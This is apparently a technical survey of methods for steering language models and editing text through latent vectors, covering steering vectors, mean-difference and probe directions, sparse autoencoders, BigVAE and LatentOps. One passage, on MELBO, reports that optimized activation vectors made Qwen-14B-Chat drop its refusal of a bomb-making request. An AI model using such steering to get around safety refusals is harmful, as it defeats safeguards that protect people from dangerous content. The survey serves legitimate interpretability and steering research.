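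Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much information about a text a single vector can supply and how much the model can predict by itself. They placed one optimized vector in front of the text at the input of Llama-3.1-8B. It could store 1,568 tokens of a book, or 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty by similar amounts in both cases, roughly 4,900 bits for the books and 4,500 for the random words. It seems to contribute a nearly fixed amount of information, which covers more tokens of ordinary prose because the model can already predict more of that text.

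Guessing from earlier words may not fully explain why random text is harder for the model to produce than natural text. In *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025), the model produced all the tokens at once from learned vectors, without access to its own earlier output, and random text was still much harder.

Kuratov and colleagues arrived at 1,568 tokens by counting a token as correct if the model predicted it from the correct previous tokens. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) let the model continue from its own output instead, and only 40% of the tokens were correct on average, because one early mistake was enough to throw off the rest. They then trained the vectors to store the text one token at a time, moving on only when the model could reproduce everything so far without an error. With this method, the model reproduced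 about 1,440 tokens perfectly on average, so the vectors can indeed store long texts.

Tarasov and colleagues also tested whether the model could use such a vector for anything else. When they put one in front of the text it encodes, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell moderately, even though the text was still in the input. When the model had to generate its answers, it lost nearly all its ability. A vector that held the text's meaning in a usable form would probably not do such damage. They call this "brittle steering".

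### The same search in GPT-2

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, applied the method to a transformer, the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. They called each sentence's vector a steering vector, a term that now more often means a direction toward a concept. The search became much easier. The Adam optimizer worked, and adding the vector at one layer, only at the first timestep, was enough for the model to write the sentence by picking the most probable token at each step.

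How well a sentence is recovered depends heavily on where the vector enters the model. The BLEU scores below compare the recovered sentences with the originals, which come from films, books, news and Wikipedia.

| Where the vector enters | At every timestep | At the first timestep only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token embeddings, before the first layer | 34.0 | – |
| Layer 6, after self-attention | 100.0 | 99.8 |
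| Layer 7, after the feed-forward part | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| All layers | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Just before the output probabilities | 6.7 | – |

A vector added just before the output can only raise or lower the scores of the same words at every step, because no layers remain to turn it into a sequence. Adding a vector once, at the start of generation, can trigger a whole sentence if it is added in the middle of the network.

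The control with random tokens gave a similar result to before. Sentences from books were the easiest to recover, the same sentences with their words shuffled were harder, and random tokens were the hardest. The gap between random and real text was larger when the vector was used only at the first timestep, which suggests that dictation is more limited in this setting.

### What the space between the vectors contains

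The search doesn't require similar sentences to have similar vectors, so any order in the space has to come from GPT-2 itself. Subramani and colleagues found some order when they ran the search eight times for each sentence from different random starting points. The eight vectors for each sentence formed a tight cluster in a two-dimensional plot of 20 sentences, and their average still recovered the sentence almost perfectly.

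This doesn't hold for every such search. Kuratov and colleagues found that vectors for the same 64-token text were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. On every path they checked between two vectors for the same text, some points decoded with errors. Their model is larger, and their vectors enter at its input rather than in its middle layers. Either difference could be the reason.

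Distances between the GPT-2 vectors also reflect meaning to some extent. On a standard set of sentence pairs, the similarity between vectors had a rank correlation of 0.52 with human similarity ratings. The correlation was 0.26 for averages of GPT-2's ordinary hidden states and 0.77 for a sentence encoder trained specifically for such comparisons.

Interpolation gave mostly fluent text. One path, from "all was hot and good" to a complaint that a turkey sandwich was "kinda blah", went through "all was good" and then a claim that the sandwich was "pretty darn good", so the topic changed before the sentiment did. Another path, from a restaurant called Four Peaks to a remark about being young, went through "four years ago", which shares the word "four" with the restaurant's name and a vague idea of time with the remark. As with Optimus, the fluency may simply come from the decoder's pretraining.

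Random sampling is a harder test of the space. Subramani and colleagues fitted a separate Gaussian to each coordinate of 4,000 vectors and drew 24 new vectors. Only five decoded to full sentences, and the other 19 gave single words or fragments such as "nomnomnom". VAE training includes a penalty to prevent this, but the search for these vectors does not. The sampling also ignored any correlations between coordinates, so a method that accounted for them might have produced more full sentences.

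### Changing sentiment

Subramani and colleagues averaged the vectors of 100 negative and 100 positive restaurant reviews separately, then edited a sentence by adding a multiple of the difference between the two averages to its vector. With multiples of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the sentence "the food is fresh and the environment is good" did not change. At 2 it became "the food is bad". At 2.5 it became "the food was produced in the past", which is not negative and barely reads as a review.

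The long stretch without any change fits another of their observations, that every point in a region around a sentence's vector decodes to that same sentence. An edit has to leave this region before the output changes, and by then it may already have gone too far. Even the successful edit, at a step of 2, dropped the mention of the environment. The region's width also varies between sentences, so no single step size suits them all. "Fries are n't worth coming back" had already become "fries are good" at a step of 0.5.

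Over the whole test set, the trade-off between changing the sentiment and keeping the wording was comparable to that of Shen and colleagues' autoencoders, although GPT-2 had not been trained for the task. Systems designed for style transfer and trained on much more of the review data did considerably better, though on a different test set. At large step sizes the outputs often repeated words, and edits from positive to negative were less fluent than edits from negative to positive.

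In the 2026 retrospective, Subramani describes these results more confidently, writing that a single direction can "flip sentiment reliably" and that the work was the first to show that a model can be steered toward a concept while it is running. The 2022 examples support "often" better than "reliably". Whether the work was first depends on what counts as steering, because in 2020 the Plug and Play Language Model had already used a classifier to adjust hidden states during generation.

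The retrospective also suggests that language models could be universal decoders. The results support this in a narrow sense, because some vector exists for nearly every sentence. But editing also requires finding the vector for each new sentence. This still takes a separate search, and the 2019 paper warned that the search was too sensitive for a simple encoder to replace it. The retrospective acknowledges that the LSTM vectors are not guaranteed to be useful for anything beyond reproducing their own sentences.

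### Steering with contrasting prompts

Most later work dropped the search. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the hidden states at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" states from the "Love" states. They then added a multiple of the difference to the hidden states of an unrelated prompt at the same layer. After "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". With a vector for weddings added at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

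The steering vector comes from states the model already computes while reading, and the procedure adds it to the states for whatever text the model reads next. The vector doesn't stand for a sentence, and no vector in the procedure could reproduce "I hate you because" on its own.

In *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) compared the two sources of vectors in Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. For each style, they averaged the vectors from the sentence search, separately averaged recorded hidden states, and steered answers with each average. For the restaurant reviews, the search ran for 150 hours, could only handle texts of up to 50 characters, and produced 470 usable vectors per layer. Recording hidden states took at most eight hours per dataset and worked for every text. The recorded states also steered more strongly, and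 the searched vectors were more prone to causing repetition, such as "sadly sadly sadly".

A steering vector that takes little compute to make can still encode more than one attribute. Konen and colleagues steered a model toward positive sentiment with a vector derived from restaurant reviews. When they asked about a typical family's day in 1980, the answer was cheerful and mostly about meals. The vector controlled sentiment, but it also encoded the topic of the reviews.

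### What this gains and loses for editing

Konen and colleagues distinguish text style transfer, which rewrites a given text, from steering, which gives a new response a certain style. Both add a vector to hidden states, but steering has no source text to work from.

| | Trained autoencoder | Search for a sentence's vector | Steering with contrasting prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How the original sentence enters | One pass through the encoder | A new search for each sentence | As words in the prompt, if at all |
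| Output at a step size of 0 | The original, if reconstruction works | The original, if the search succeeded | Whatever the model would have written anyway |
| Path between two sentences | Yes | Yes | No, since neither has a single code |
| Training before use | Encoder and usually decoder | None | None |

The main advantage is convenience, since the same vector works with any prompt and with text of any length. There is also no reconstruction step in which a name or number could be lost. If the prompt contains the sentence and asks for a new version, the model can attend to the original words as it writes, which should help it preserve details that a single latent code might drop.

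Steering a frozen model without an autoencoder means losing a fixed starting point. With an autoencoder, a step of 0 returns the original sentence, so any change at a larger step comes from the vector or from faulty reconstruction. With a steered model, the instruction to rewrite the sentence already changes it, and the vector only adjusts the result. If the new version is more polite, the instruction may be the cause. Measuring the vector's effect therefore requires a comparison with the prompt alone, of the kind that the benchmark AxBench provides.

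Much of the later literature is about steering responses rather than rewriting existing text. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), for example, aims to modify a model's responses during a conversation. Success at that task is little evidence that the same vectors could make a small change to an existing paragraph. A steering vector can also fail or have the opposite effect on some prompts, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes.

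### More traits, new tasks and several vectors at once

Demonstrations of steering usually involve a few attributes, such as sentiment, and one vector at a time. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested 36 writing preferences, from bullet points to rhyme, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each preference, they had the model answer everyday questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, under instructions to show the trait or avoid it. The steering vector was the mean-difference vector between the two groups of answers. They picked the layer and step size that expressed the trait most strongly while keeping the text coherent, with other language models scoring both from 0 to 100.

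Results varied widely, even on the kind of question used to produce the vectors. Formal and informal tone, bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis worked well in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format, tweet style and conditional sentences were among the worst in both. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for traits that affect the whole text and that models often show without steering. Rhyme, for example, matters mainly at the ends of lines, but steering applies the vector equally to every token. Some traits worked very well in only one model, such as emojis in Qwen and onomatopoeia in Llama. When steering failed, Qwen's output tended to become incoherent, while Llama's tended not to show the trait.

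When the same vectors and settings were used to summarize documents and write emails, many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries. Second-person narration and the use of headers transferred badly in both models, while tweet style became stronger. Part of the drop may have causes other than the new tasks. The settings were the best ones found on the original questions, so some decline was likely on anything else, and a different judge scored the summaries and emails on a different scale. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but the change in which traits work suggests that the vectors contain something specific to short answers.

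Every way of combining two vectors weakened the traits, which had each averaged between 70 and 80 for expression on their own. The table shows the average expression of the two traits and the coherence of the text.

| How the two vectors combine | Qwen: expression | Qwen: coherence | Llama: expression | Llama: coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove their overlap, then add | 47 | 37 | 57 | 56 |
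| Add each at a different layer | 50 | 41 | 53 | 48 |
| Average them at their tuned strengths | 45 | 48 | 52 | 65 |
| Scale to equal length, average, add at layer 16 | 37 | 97 | 46 | 95 |
| Scale to equal length, average, add at layer 20 | 56 | 76 | 49 | 88 |

Scaling the vectors to equal length kept the text coherent, but one trait often dominated the other. On the summaries and emails, expression of the traits kept falling as more vectors were added, up to four. With four, the judge's average rating for most methods was that the traits were absent or contradicted. With equal-length vectors, coherence rose as more were added. This is at least partly because the method averages the vectors and multiplies the result by a fixed step size, so with four vectors each trait gets a quarter of the push it would get alone. A larger step might restore some of the traits, as Subbiah and colleagues point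 out, but it would need tuning again for each number of vectors. The methods that don't divide the push this way produced incoherent text instead.

The study covers two fairly small models, and not every combination could be tuned, so larger models or better settings might improve the results. The editing scores measure whether a summary is sarcastic or full of similes and whether it reads coherently, but not whether it remains faithful to the source document.

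## Finding a direction and moving a sentence along it

Most of the edits described so far added a mean-difference vector to a code, scaled by trial and error. A direction can also come from a classifier, from the overall spread of the codes, from a sparse autoencoder, or from a search for whatever changes the model's behavior most. Some methods follow a curved path instead of a straight line. Every method has to keep the code in a region where the decoder still writes sensible text.

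### Mean differences

The mean-difference vector needs two sets of texts, N with the attribute and M without it. If h(y) is the code of text y, the vector is

v = (1/N) Σ h(yᵢ⁺) − (1/M) Σ h(yⱼ⁻)

Small sets can be enough. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes computing v from 50 synthetic texts on each side.

Averaging cancels differences between individual texts but keeps every difference between the two groups, wanted or not. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, encountered this problem when computing a smile vector for a VAE of face images. About 40% of the men in the photo collection were smiling, compared with 53% of the women, so removing a smile also made a face look more masculine. White duplicated photos until smiling was equally common among men and women, then recomputed the vector, and the side effect disappeared.

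This fix requires a label for the unwanted attribute, which isn't always available. The people who labeled the photos tended to call dark ones blurry, so White's vector for removing blur also brightened the picture, and there were no brightness labels to balance. White instead ran a blur filter over ordinary photos and compared the average codes before and after, so that the two groups differed only in blur.

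The equivalent for text is to rewrite each sentence in the other tone, so that both groups cover the same topics. This should help keep the topic out of vectors like the one Konen and colleagues took from restaurant reviews, which added meals to an answer about family life.

### An example with two axes

Suppose the codes of restaurant reviews have two coordinates, sentiment and length. Positive reviews average (1, 0.5) and negative ones (−1, −0.5), so positive reviews tend to be longer. Within each class, the variance is 1 for sentiment and 0.25 for length, and the two coordinates vary independently.

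The mean difference is (1, 0.5) − (−1, −0.5) = (2, 1). If the codes in each class follow a Gaussian, the best linear classifier divides each coordinate of the mean difference by that coordinate's variance, which gives (2/1, 1/0.25) = (2, 4). So the best direction for reading sentiment points mostly along the length coordinate.

The classes are two standard deviations apart on both coordinates, so length is as informative as sentiment. But the length values are half as large, so the classifier has to give them a larger weight for the two coordinates to have equal influence. When the same weights are used as a direction for editing, the larger weight produces a larger change in length.

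The table shows the effect of moving a typical negative review, at (−1, −0.5), a distance of about 2.24 along either direction. The classifier computes a review's score as 2 × sentiment + 4 × length and labels the review positive when the score is above 0.

| Direction | New code | Classifier's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (−1, −0.5) | −4 |
| Mean difference | (1, 0.5) | 4 |
| Classifier weights | (0, 1.5) | 6 |

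Moving the review along the mean difference turns it into a typical positive one. Moving it along the classifier weights leaves it neutral in sentiment and two standard deviations longer than a typical positive review, yet the classifier gives it the highest score of all. Anyone who checked the edit with the classifier that supplied the direction would therefore choose the wrong method. Moving further along the weights until sentiment reaches 1 gives (1, 3.5), which is six standard deviations too long, and the decoder has probably never decoded anything like it.

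The mean difference isn't a pure sentiment direction either, because moving along it also lengthens the review. Applying White's balancing here, by comparing only positive and negative reviews of the same length, would give a difference of (2, 0).

### Between the classifier and the mean difference

Real codes have hundreds or thousands of coordinates that vary together. The variances then become a covariance matrix Σ, which also records how pairs of coordinates vary together within a class. With Δμ for the mean difference, the best linear classifier points along Σ⁻¹Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker studied a family of directions that includes both this and the mean difference:

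w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix. When λ is close to 0 the direction is close to the classifier's weights, and when λ is very large it is the mean difference. In the two-axis example, setting λ to the average variance, 0.625, gives about (1.23, 1.14).

For a fair comparison between directions, the step sizes were adjusted so that a step along any of them changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. Otherwise a direction could seem more effective just because its step changed the predictions more.

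Reading worked best when λ was near the average variance. A random text with the concept then scored above a random text without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% when the direction was the mean difference. Steering was strongest with λ between 10 and 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference.

How well the best probe steered the model depended on the concept. For truthfulness, it changed the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, it did about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction did 27–56% better. But most of that gain came from using different kinds of text to find the direction and to test it. When the texts were of the same kind, the gain disappeared in two of the three models and shrank in the third. The mean difference is therefore a sensible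 default, and an intermediate direction is worth trying when there is time to tune it.

Probe weights also depend more than mean differences do on which examples are in the training set. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports training each probe five times on different parts of the data and comparing the two least similar results. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the typical similarity was 0.82 to 0.84 for probe weights and 0.99 for mean differences.

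Probes have an advantage for reading because they can separate two groups even when the line between the groups' averages does so poorly, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out. Someone who already has a good probe can also convert it to the mean difference direction. For the best classifier, this means multiplying its weights by the covariance matrix of all the codes, both classes together. In the example, the weights (2, 4) become (6, 3), which points the same way as (2, 1).

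A direction can also come from another model. Sadeghi and Becker ran neutral texts through pairs of models and fitted a linear map from the hidden states of one to those of the other. Probes transferred through the map kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect, and in 11 of 12 cases this was a smaller share than the probes kept. The maps fitted texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, which may explain part of the loss.

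### Directions found without labels

Principal component analysis uses only the codes. The first principal component is the unit vector v for which the values v·z vary most across all codes, and each later component does the same among directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. In the two-axis example, the first component points along (1, 0.3), close to sentiment, because the gap between the classes creates much of the variation. If the variance of length within each class were 9 instead of 0.25, the first component would point almost exactly along length.

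Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the data vary most, but someone then has to work out what that direction represents. Researchers have asked human judges to do this for language VAEs. One way to target a specific attribute is to take the principal component of the differences between paired prompts, such as an honest and a dishonest version of the same instruction.

Sparse autoencoders require much more data and computation, but they supply thousands of directions at once. Prism, a research tool that Linus Lee built in 2023 and 2024, applies them to sentence codes from a text autoencoder. Lee encoded about 31 million sentences and trained SAEs to rebuild each code from a few features. The training loss was

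‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where x is the code, x̂ its reconstruction and fᵢ the amount of feature i. The second term penalizes using many features at once.

One of the SAEs has about 8,000 features for codes of 1,024 numbers. GPT-4 labeled each feature based on the sentences in which it was strongest, and the labels range from "Sweet Treats and Baking" to "Starts with letter 'P'". Someone who wants to make an edit can search the labels for a matching feature, but there may not be one. Lee tried training SAEs with 8, 16, 32 and 64 times as many features as there are numbers in the code, and only the smallest gave good results.

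A different approach looks for vectors that have a large effect on the model, whatever the effect is. A method from 2024 called MELBO (short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors") adds a vector θ of fixed length R at an early layer and adjusts θ to change a later layer as much as possible. In its simplest form, it maximizes

Σ ‖Z_t(θ) − Z_t(0)‖²

where Z_t is the later layer's hidden state at token t, with the vector and without it. One prompt can be enough. On a request for bomb-making instructions that Qwen-14B-Chat normally refuses, the search produced 32 vectors, each perpendicular to the others. Most only changed the wording of the refusal. Two made the model answer as if the question were about Dungeons & Dragons or Minecraft, and two removed the refusal.

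Random vectors of the same length mostly just rephrased the usual answer, so the search finds unusual directions. But the length R has to be chosen carefully, since a vector that is too short does nothing and one that is too long produces gibberish. The method also can't search for a chosen trait such as politeness. It is useful for revealing behavior that nobody thought to look for, though some of that behavior may come from hidden states that ordinary text never produces.

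### Building the directions into the space

The methods so far work in the latent space as it is. *Quasi-symbolic Semantic Geometry over Transformer-based Variational AutoEncoder* (Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas, 2022) instead trains a space around semantic roles, which describe what each phrase contributes to the event in a sentence. In "animals require oxygen for survival", "animals" fills the role ARG0 (roughly, the doer), "require" is the predicate, "oxygen" fills ARG1 (what the action applies to), and "for survival" gives the purpose. A role together with its words, such as ARG0-animals, is a feature that someone might want to change without changing the others.

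The model builds on Optimus and takes the sequence of roles as input along with the words. Its prior depends on the roles, which encourages sentences with the same structure to have nearby codes. An ordinary VAE uses one Gaussian prior for all sentences.

In their account, each role-content pair occupies a convex cone, a region that contains αz₁ + βz₂ whenever it contains z₁ and z₂, for any nonnegative α and β. A sentence lies where the cones of all its pairs overlap. Adding or averaging the codes of two sentences about animals should therefore give another sentence about animals, but subtracting one code from the other may not.

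The results fit this prediction. Adding "animals require food for survival" and "animals require warmth for survival" produced sentences such as "animals eat plants" and "animals produce milk". Subtracting "the water is warm" from "water vapor is invisible" produced sentences about quartz and igneous rock. But the results also fit a simpler explanation. If all sentences about water share one component, subtraction cancels it whether or not the region is a cone.

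To change one feature, Zhang and colleagues used guided traversal, which takes its route from a decision tree:

1. Encode sentences with each of two predicates, such as "causes" and "means".
2. Train a decision tree to tell the two groups apart. Each question in the tree concerns one coordinate, for example whether coordinate 21 is at most −0.035.
3. Find the shortest path in the tree between a "causes" region and a "means" region.
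4. Change the sentence's coordinates one at a time to meet the conditions along the path, and decode after each change.

The eighth change turned "fire causes chemical change" into "fire means chemical change". Later changes produced "combustion means burning" and finally "fire is corrosive", which contains neither predicate. In the other direction, a sentence about winter was about drought for much of the path. Of 100 sentences with "causes", 71 ended up with "means", but this figure covers only the predicate, and the rest of the sentence may have changed too. In practice, someone would have to read the output after each change and keep the best one.

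The decision tree can guide an edit only if it can distinguish the groups. Its accuracy was 87% for "causes" and "means", 95% for "water" and "something" as ARG1, and only 58% for conditional ("if … then …") and simple sentences. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many regions overlap, and they tested only sentences that explain elementary science. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* describes later work in which an invertible network trained with cluster labels separated the regions better.

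### How far to move

With a mean-difference vector, a step size of 1 equals the distance from the average text without the attribute to the average text with it, so 1 is a reasonable value to try first.

Another option is to train a model to make changes of a chosen size. In *CEV-LM*, Moorjani, Krishnan and Sundaram (2024) used an editor that takes a sentence and an edit vector and splits the vector into a strength and a direction. For each amount of change, they selected pairs of reviews that shared at least half their words and differed in the attribute by nearly that amount, then trained the editor to turn one review in each pair into the other.

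The attributes describe the shape of a text, such as its speed, which is how quickly the content changes from one stretch of words to the next. The average error against the requested change was about 15%, compared with 42% for the best of four other methods. A request to raise speed by 2.0 raised it by about 1.76. Small changes in how indirectly a text covers its content were harder to produce, and a request for 0.125 produced only 0.064. To reach this precision, the method needs a new training set for each amount of change.

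### Why averaging shrinks codes

Interpolation moves between two codes instead of adding a direction to one. The simplest version is z_t = (1 − t)z₁ + tz₂, where t goes from 0 to 1. In a space with many dimensions, the code vectors in the middle are too short.

The norm of a code is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. If a code has d coordinates, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, its norm is close to √d. With 768 coordinates, that is about 27.7. The standard deviation of the norm is only about 0.7, so nearly all codes lie in a thin shell around the origin.

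At the midpoint of two independent codes, each coordinate is (a + b)/2, which has a variance of ½. The norm is then about √384, or 19.6, more than 11 standard deviations below the usual value. A decoder trained on codes from the shell has almost never received one this short. *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models* (2017) notes that the midpoint is shorter by a factor of √2 whatever the number of dimensions. But the shell is as thin with 768 dimensions as with 100, so the midpoint is more standard deviations away from it. White's figures for 100 dimensions are a drop from about 10 to 7, or just over four standard deviations.

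The average of n independent codes has a norm of about 27.7/√n, so it shrinks as more codes are averaged and is less than 9 for ten codes. The codes of real sentences on the same subject have something in common, so their average shrinks less, and what remains is mostly what they share. A mean-difference vector works for the same reason.

Several formulas restore the norm. *Revisiting Latent-Space Interpolation via a Quantitative Evaluation Framework* (2021) gives the first three in the table below. The last column shows the norm at the midpoint between two codes of norm 27.7. It assumes the codes are perpendicular, because independent codes with many dimensions nearly are.

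| Method | Code at t | Norm at the midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | (1 − t)z₁ + tz₂ | 19.6 |
| Normalized | Linear result divided by √((1 − t)² + t²) | 27.7 |
| Spherical | [sin((1 − t)θ)z₁ + sin(tθ)z₂] / sin θ, where θ is the angle between the codes | 27.7 |
| Rescaled | Linear result, stretched to norm (1 − t)‖z₁‖ + t‖z₂‖ | 27.7 |

The formulas give different results when the codes are alike, as they often are in editing. The normalized formula assumes independent codes, so the midpoint it gives between two nearly identical codes is too long, with a norm of about 39. The spherical formula avoids this, and *Follow the Energy, Find the Path* (2025) recommends it for VAEs because their codes lie near a sphere. But *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models* (2025) shows that if the two codes have different norms, the norm along the spherical path can fall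 outside the range between them. Stretching the linear result to the interpolated norm avoids both problems and also works for averages of more than two codes.

A code can have the correct norm and still be a bad code, as *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) points out for images. For example, a code with 27.7 in one coordinate and 0 in the other 767 has an ordinary norm but looks nothing like a random draw. White also warned of "dead zones", which resemble the holes that Xu and colleagues found in text VAEs. Rescaling also doesn't determine what the midpoint between two unrelated texts should mean.

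The basic edit instead makes the code too long. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length raises the code's norm from 27.7 to 39.2. Rescaling restores the norm, but it also shrinks the original code's component by about 30%, which loses some of the content.

### BigVAE and guidance while writing

BigVAE, a text VAE built from the language model Mistral 7B, depends on rescaling. Its encoder turns 64 tokens into a code of 768 numbers, and its decoder turns the code back into text. Both are copies of Mistral with small trainable additions to the weights. In a second stage of training, the decoder receives the preceding text as well as the code, and learns to generate both the encoded 64 tokens and the 64 that follow. The same code can therefore produce different text in different contexts.

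Averaging and interpolation didn't work in the first version. Its developer traced the problem to a KL weight of 0.01, and raising the weight to 0.1 fixed it. The sampling code then stretches each average to the mean norm of the latent codes that went into it, or sets the norm to 25, close to the 27.7 expected of a standard Gaussian. This rescaling was not enough by itself, because the space between the latent codes first had to decode to something sensible.

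BigVAE writes a long text in spans of 64 tokens, encoding each span before it writes the next. This makes it possible to adjust the code between spans:

z′ = (1 − w)z + wg, rescaled

Here z is the code of the latest span, g is the code of a guiding text and w is the weight given to g. For topic guidance, g is the code of the paragraph's first span, which keeps the following spans on topic. The developer also mixed in the average code of several excerpts of ordinary prose, because without it the model's writing was mediocre.

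The weight w can also rise from span to span. If g is the code of the desired ending, the text then starts freely and moves toward that ending. A prompt can't easily do this, because the ending would have to appear in the text before the story reaches it.

The evidence consists of sample passages with mixed results. Without measurements, it's hard to say how often BigVAE works. In one test, the context was a girl walking her dog on a clear day, and the guiding text described a sudden downpour. Of four attempts, one brought rain and a soaked dog, and another had the girl walk into a spring of water. The other two had no rain, and one of them had a blinding sun. Another user, who tried the released code for a separate project, reported that the encoded vectors steered poorly and did not reconstruct their own text well. The user suspected that the published examples were cherry-picked, but acknowledged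 that they might have used the code incorrectly.

### Three ways to apply a feature in Prism

SAE features often overlap. In Lee's example, a feature for mentions of the US government may point partly in the same direction as one for economics, because the two subjects often occur together. Pushing strongly along the first then also adds economics. Lee tried three ways of applying a feature with direction d to a code x.

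Addition is the basic edit, x′ = x + αd.

SAE intervention encodes x into a list of feature amounts, sets the chosen feature to the desired amount, and decodes the list. It then adds back the part of x that the SAE had failed to reconstruct.

Feature gradients start from the result of addition and adjust x′ in many small steps to minimize

‖encode(x′) − f*‖²

where f* is the list of feature amounts that the edited code should have. If the push has also raised the economics feature, these steps lower it again.

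Lee applied the feature "Nautical terms and situations" to two sentences about research on language and software. The second sentence ended with the hope that software interfaces would "help us become clearer thinkers and more prolific dreamers".

| Method | How the edited text ends |
| --- | --- |
| Addition | "make more fragile and colorful vessels and navigate faster and more dreamily" |
| SAE intervention | "help crews become more proficient and more brilliant navigators" |
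| Feature gradients | "become better thinkers and more prolific swimmers" |

Feature gradients kept more of the original wording than the other methods, but even this version replaced the narrator with a woman training her crew and dropped the software. Lee selected the examples by hand and did not compare the methods systematically, so the examples show what the methods can do but not how they typically perform.

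SAE intervention is addition with a step size that allows for how much of the feature was already there. An SAE's decoder adds up features, so changing the amount of one from f to f* changes the decoded result by (f* − f)d. Once the unreconstructed part is added back, the edit is x′ = x + (f* − f)d. Lee expected SAE intervention to give cleaner edits than addition because the SAE has learned to separate overlapping features, but only feature gradients do anything about the overlap. If SAE intervention and addition used the same d, the difference between their outputs came from the step size or from chance in decoding.

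In Lee's experience, addition worked best for broad changes of topic or style, and feature gradients worked best for narrow ones, such as mentioning a particular word or number. This may be because a change of topic should also change related features. For example, a text about ships should probably mention crews and harbors too.

### Following an energy function

LatentOps replaces the fixed direction with one that is recalculated as the code moves. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Composable Text Controls in Latent Space with ODEs*, built it on a VAE with codes of 64 numbers, using a small BERT as the encoder and a mostly frozen GPT-2 as the decoder. For each attribute, they trained a small neural network to predict the attribute from the code, with 200 labeled examples per class. These classifiers define an energy, which is low when the code has all the attributes wanted:

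E(z) = −Σ λᵢ log pᵢ(aᵢ | z)

Here pᵢ(aᵢ | z) is the probability that classifier i gives to the wanted value aᵢ, and λᵢ is the weight of that attribute. To edit a sentence, LatentOps starts at its code and solves the differential equation

dz = ½ β(t) ∇E(z) dt

with time t running backward from T to 0. The gradient ∇E points toward higher energy, so running time backward moves the code toward lower energy. The function β(t) sets the speed. Adding an attribute means adding a term to the energy, with no retraining of the VAE or the other classifiers.

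Liu and colleagues derived the equation from a distribution that also includes the VAE's Gaussian prior, but the prior's terms cancel, so nothing in the final equation pulls the code back toward the region where the decoder was trained. The edit stays close to the original only because it starts there and runs for a limited time.

If the classifier in this equation is linear with weights w, like a linear probe, the gradient always points along w. The sentence then moves in a straight line, slowing as the classifier becomes more confident that it has the target attribute. In the two-axis example, it would move along (2, 4) and mostly change length. LatentOps uses nonlinear classifiers, so its path can bend. But these classifiers are also trained to detect an attribute rather than change it, and following their gradient can still change the wrong property.

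On restaurant reviews, a separate classifier judged 95% of LatentOps's sentiment edits successful, and the edits scored 54 BLEU against the originals. The strongest competing system, DiRR, reached 96% and 61.5 BLEU, but it trained on about 440,000 labeled sentences, while LatentOps used 400. Three human judges rated LatentOps slightly higher than DiRR, 3.27 to 3.13 on a scale from 1 to 4. On Amazon product comments, LatentOps's accuracy was only 72%.

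The path accounts for only part of LatentOps's accuracy. After solving the equation, LatentOps adds a little random noise to the final code 20 times, decodes each version, and keeps the one that best combines the new attribute with the original wording. With 2 candidates instead of 20, accuracy was 75%. Selecting among candidates would probably also help simpler methods, including plain addition.

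Liu and colleagues also changed several attributes one after another, making formal, positive sentences informal, then negative, then present tense. The table shows the share of outputs with each wanted attribute after each edit.

| After the edit to | Informal | Negative | Present tense | BLEU with the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informal | 85% | 7% | 7% | 64.2 |
| Negative | 75% | 92% | 7% | 42.1 |
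| Present tense | 61% | 83% | 74% | 20.7 |

Each edit partly undid the earlier ones, and by the end little of the original wording remained. Some loss of wording is unavoidable, because changing the tense changes the verbs. Changing sentiment and tense together worked better, with 95% accuracy on each and 37.1 BLEU, though that test changed two attributes instead of three. All the tests used single sentences, and Liu and colleagues caution that longer texts may behave differently.

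Working with a short code is also fast. LatentOps generated 150 sentences with chosen attributes in 5.5 seconds. FUDGE, which adjusts word probabilities during generation, took 36 seconds, and the Plug and Play Language Model took 53 minutes.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what labels and data are available and on how well someone can specify the edit in advance.

| Situation | Method to try first |
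| --- | --- |
| Labeled texts for one attribute | Mean difference, with topic and length balanced between the groups |
| A good probe but no time to collect new labels | The probe's weights multiplied by the covariance of the codes |
| A few hundred labels for each of several attributes | An energy function, changing all the attributes together |
| A large unlabeled collection and many different edits | SAE features |
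| Changing one participant or the verb in short factual sentences | A VAE trained on semantic roles, with guided traversal |
| An example of the desired topic or ending | The example's code, mixed in and rescaled |
| No particular edit in mind | Principal components, or vectors optimized for a large effect |

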